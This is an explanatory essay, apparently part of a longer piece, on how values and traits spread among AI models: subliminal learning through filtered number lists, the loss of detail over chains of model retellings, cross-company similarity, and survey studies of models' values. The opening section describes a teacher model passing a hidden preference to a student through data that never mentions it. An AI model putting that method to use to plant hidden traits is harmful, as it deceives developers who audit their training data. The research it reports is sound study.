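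### Can a trait pass through unrelated data?

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pick up another model's preferences from data that never mentioned them, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers containing anything but numbers and separators, train a "student" model on the rest, and ask the student to name its favourite animal. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to answer cats.

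Nothing quite like this happens when people learn from each other, and it would be a problem for developers who rely on reading their training data. But the effect seems fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 lists at a time, using several versions of LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when given the same opening instruction as during training, but in only about 13% without it. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA.

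This is good evidence that subliminal learning doesn't reliably spread traits among the small open models that Nief and colleagues tested. It is weaker evidence about larger commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. A liking for wolves is also a much simpler trait than a moral outlook.

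### What happens when models retell a text?

Models also pass information to one another without training, as when one summarises a report and another rewrites the summary. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested this with chains of 100 retellings by Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, running each chain 100 times. Each copy of the model saw only the previous version and an instruction to share the important parts.

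| | Original text | After 100 retellings |
|---|---|---|
| Details in a news story about libraries | 26 | 8.8 |
| Perspectives in a text about data privacy | 3 | 0.91 |
| Share of privacy texts that mention trade-offs | 100% | 59% |
| Gap between the most and least confident of ten texts, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 4.8 | 0.6 |

Most of the lost details disappeared within the first 20 retellings. The name of the city always survived, while words expressing doubt usually disappeared almost at once. People found the final versions more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

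Cautious texts became more confident and confident ones became more cautious, until nearly all of the ten texts were close to 4.4 on the scale. Drift would have taken them in different directions in different runs, so it isn't the cause of the loss of perspectives, even though that loss looks like the loss of minority views in a small population. The convergence resembles cultural attraction in folk tales, and having more models retell the text wouldn't help if they all shared the same tendencies.

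Perez and colleagues found similar attraction in 1,800 chains of 50 steps, using six models and 20 starting texts. They measured its strength by checking how well a text's starting properties predicted its final ones. Attraction is strong if a rude text and a polite one end up equally polite, and weak if the difference between them remains. It was weakest when models were asked to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, and strongest when they were asked to continue the text. Rudeness and other "toxic" language disappeared quickly.

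The instructions therefore matter a great deal. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked models for the important parts, and their news story shrank from 195 words to about 50, so it had to lose details. They also counted a perspective as present only if at least two of its keywords remained, so they could have missed a perspective that a model had reworded. Unlike villagers retelling a tale, developers can give every model the original text.

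### How similar are different companies' models?

If one company's system lacks a value, another company's system might have it. That depends on how much the systems differ.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

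Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy to beat, because two answers to the same request will be similar even if their ideas differ. They found that 20 to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original study's pairs passed that score two to three times as often, so this doesn't explain all of the similarity. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river. Neither study collected such metaphors from people, who might also have chosen rivers very often.

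Similar metaphors don't necessarily mean similar values, but surveys have also found similarities in models' views. Lopez-Sola and colleagues surveyed eight models from six laboratories and found that the models agreed on around half of 119 positions. All favoured cooperation and harmony with nature, for example, but only two endorsed collectivism. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) describes a small exploratory test in which models from different companies showed surprisingly little concern about digital minds replacing biological humans, provided that the gains in welfare were large enough. If a view like this is widespread among models, users can't avoid it by switching to another company's model.

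### Who are the founders of an AI system?

Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text (*pretraining*), then shape how it answers (*post-training*), partly by rewarding responses that people prefer. Pretraining draws on the writing of a huge number of people, but far fewer decide how the model should behave afterwards. *How Amanda Askell is teaching Claude to make ethical decisions* (Heilweil, 2026) places Askell, the main author of *Claude's Constitution*, at the centre of Anthropic's work on its models' ethics.

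The people who wrote the pretraining text are a much broader group than any design team, but they aren't a random sample of humanity. Tunguz (2026) notes in *AI Worldviews* that 46% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, is in English. People who have never published anything are missing, and censors influence what others can write. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a Why Evolution Is True blog post that quotes an Economist article at length, describes research on this by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who put political questions to models in English and 37 other languages. Questions in a country's language tended to draw answers more favourable to its government when the country's media was less free.

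A test by The Economist suggests that pretraining text can shape values strongly. Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, rated God as extremely important and answered that it was "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". Its designers live in the 21st century, so these answers presumably didn't come from them.

The magazine gave 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about their beliefs since 1981. It placed each model on two scales, one from traditional to secular and one from concern with survival to self-expression. Most models were secular and favoured self-expression, often more so than the population of any country. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was much more traditional.

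Tunguz points out that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 and V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular scale, while R1 was almost identical to OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is not what we would expect if models simply inherited their makers' values. He suggests that the DeepSeek models differ because of post-training and that R1 and GPT-4o are alike because they share training data. His explanation is plausible, though the survey can't confirm it. Even if he is right, the makers would still have influence, because they choose the post-training.

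Other comparisons give mixed results. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a Washington Post test of Arya, a model that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on Christian values and conservative principles. Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, found that some Chinese models criticise the Chinese government, and one plainly stated that China violates human rights. The Logic describes a comparison that suggested American models may spread Canadian values. But Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports a study that found models tend to share the outlook of the companies and countries that build them.

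These results are compatible if makers can shift some of a model's answers without replacing everything it learned from other people's writing. For instance, Grok was more conservative than other models on gun control but about as liberal on social issues overall.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared the two stages of training more directly. They gave models questions about how good, safe, enticing and alive the world is, which 5,171 adults had also answered. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained scored within the normal human range on three of these scales and just below it on the fourth. After post-training, its scores for good, safe and alive were significantly lower and fell below the human range. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that post-training can move a model away from typical human answers even when developers probably didn't intend this.

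Surveys are an imperfect way to measure a model's values. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes that models' answers can depend heavily on a question's wording. It also criticises earlier studies for ignoring how answers to different questions are related. For example, a model might match a country's average on religion and on divorce but combine the two views in a way that hardly anyone there does. Some of the distance between the two DeepSeek models could come from problems like these.

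#### Views that a model knows but rarely expresses

Broad training data doesn't guarantee a broad range of answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that people's preferences varied widely within each country, while most models gave secular answers that favoured self-expression. The main exception was Hindi, in which some models gave more traditional answers.

The missing views may still be in the weights. A model can describe a moral view that it almost never expresses unprompted, much as a person can carry a recessive gene without showing any sign of it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied. This is an advantage over a founding population, which can't recover a gene that none of its members carries. But users can only ask for views they know exist, and a model that can describe a view may not take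 it into account when making decisions.

### What can designers do that founders can't?

Designers can choose whom to consult, examine the result and try again. If they find that a model ignores the interests of disabled people, they can ask disabled people what is missing and retrain it.

But designers have to notice the problem first, and a team is least likely to test for a value that none of its members holds. Large-scale measurements may not help much. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 conversations and compared Claude models on four scales, such as warmth against rigour. Earlier work by the same researchers had identified more than 3,000 separate values. Four scales are far easier to understand than 3,000 values, but a rare value could vanish without visibly changing a model's position on any of them. Average genetic diversity likewise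 barely changes when a population loses rare variants.

The two cases also differ in how many people a mistake affects. When ten people with an unusual outlook start a colony, everyone else lives as before. A single AI system could serve billions of people, so a gap in its values could affect most of the world at once.

A system whose values turn out badly may also have no rivals to replace it, which is the problem Hanson sees in modern cultures. Only a few companies build the leading AI models, which are alike in many ways. These companies compete, but customers mostly choose a model for its performance and price, and they may never find out which values it lacks.
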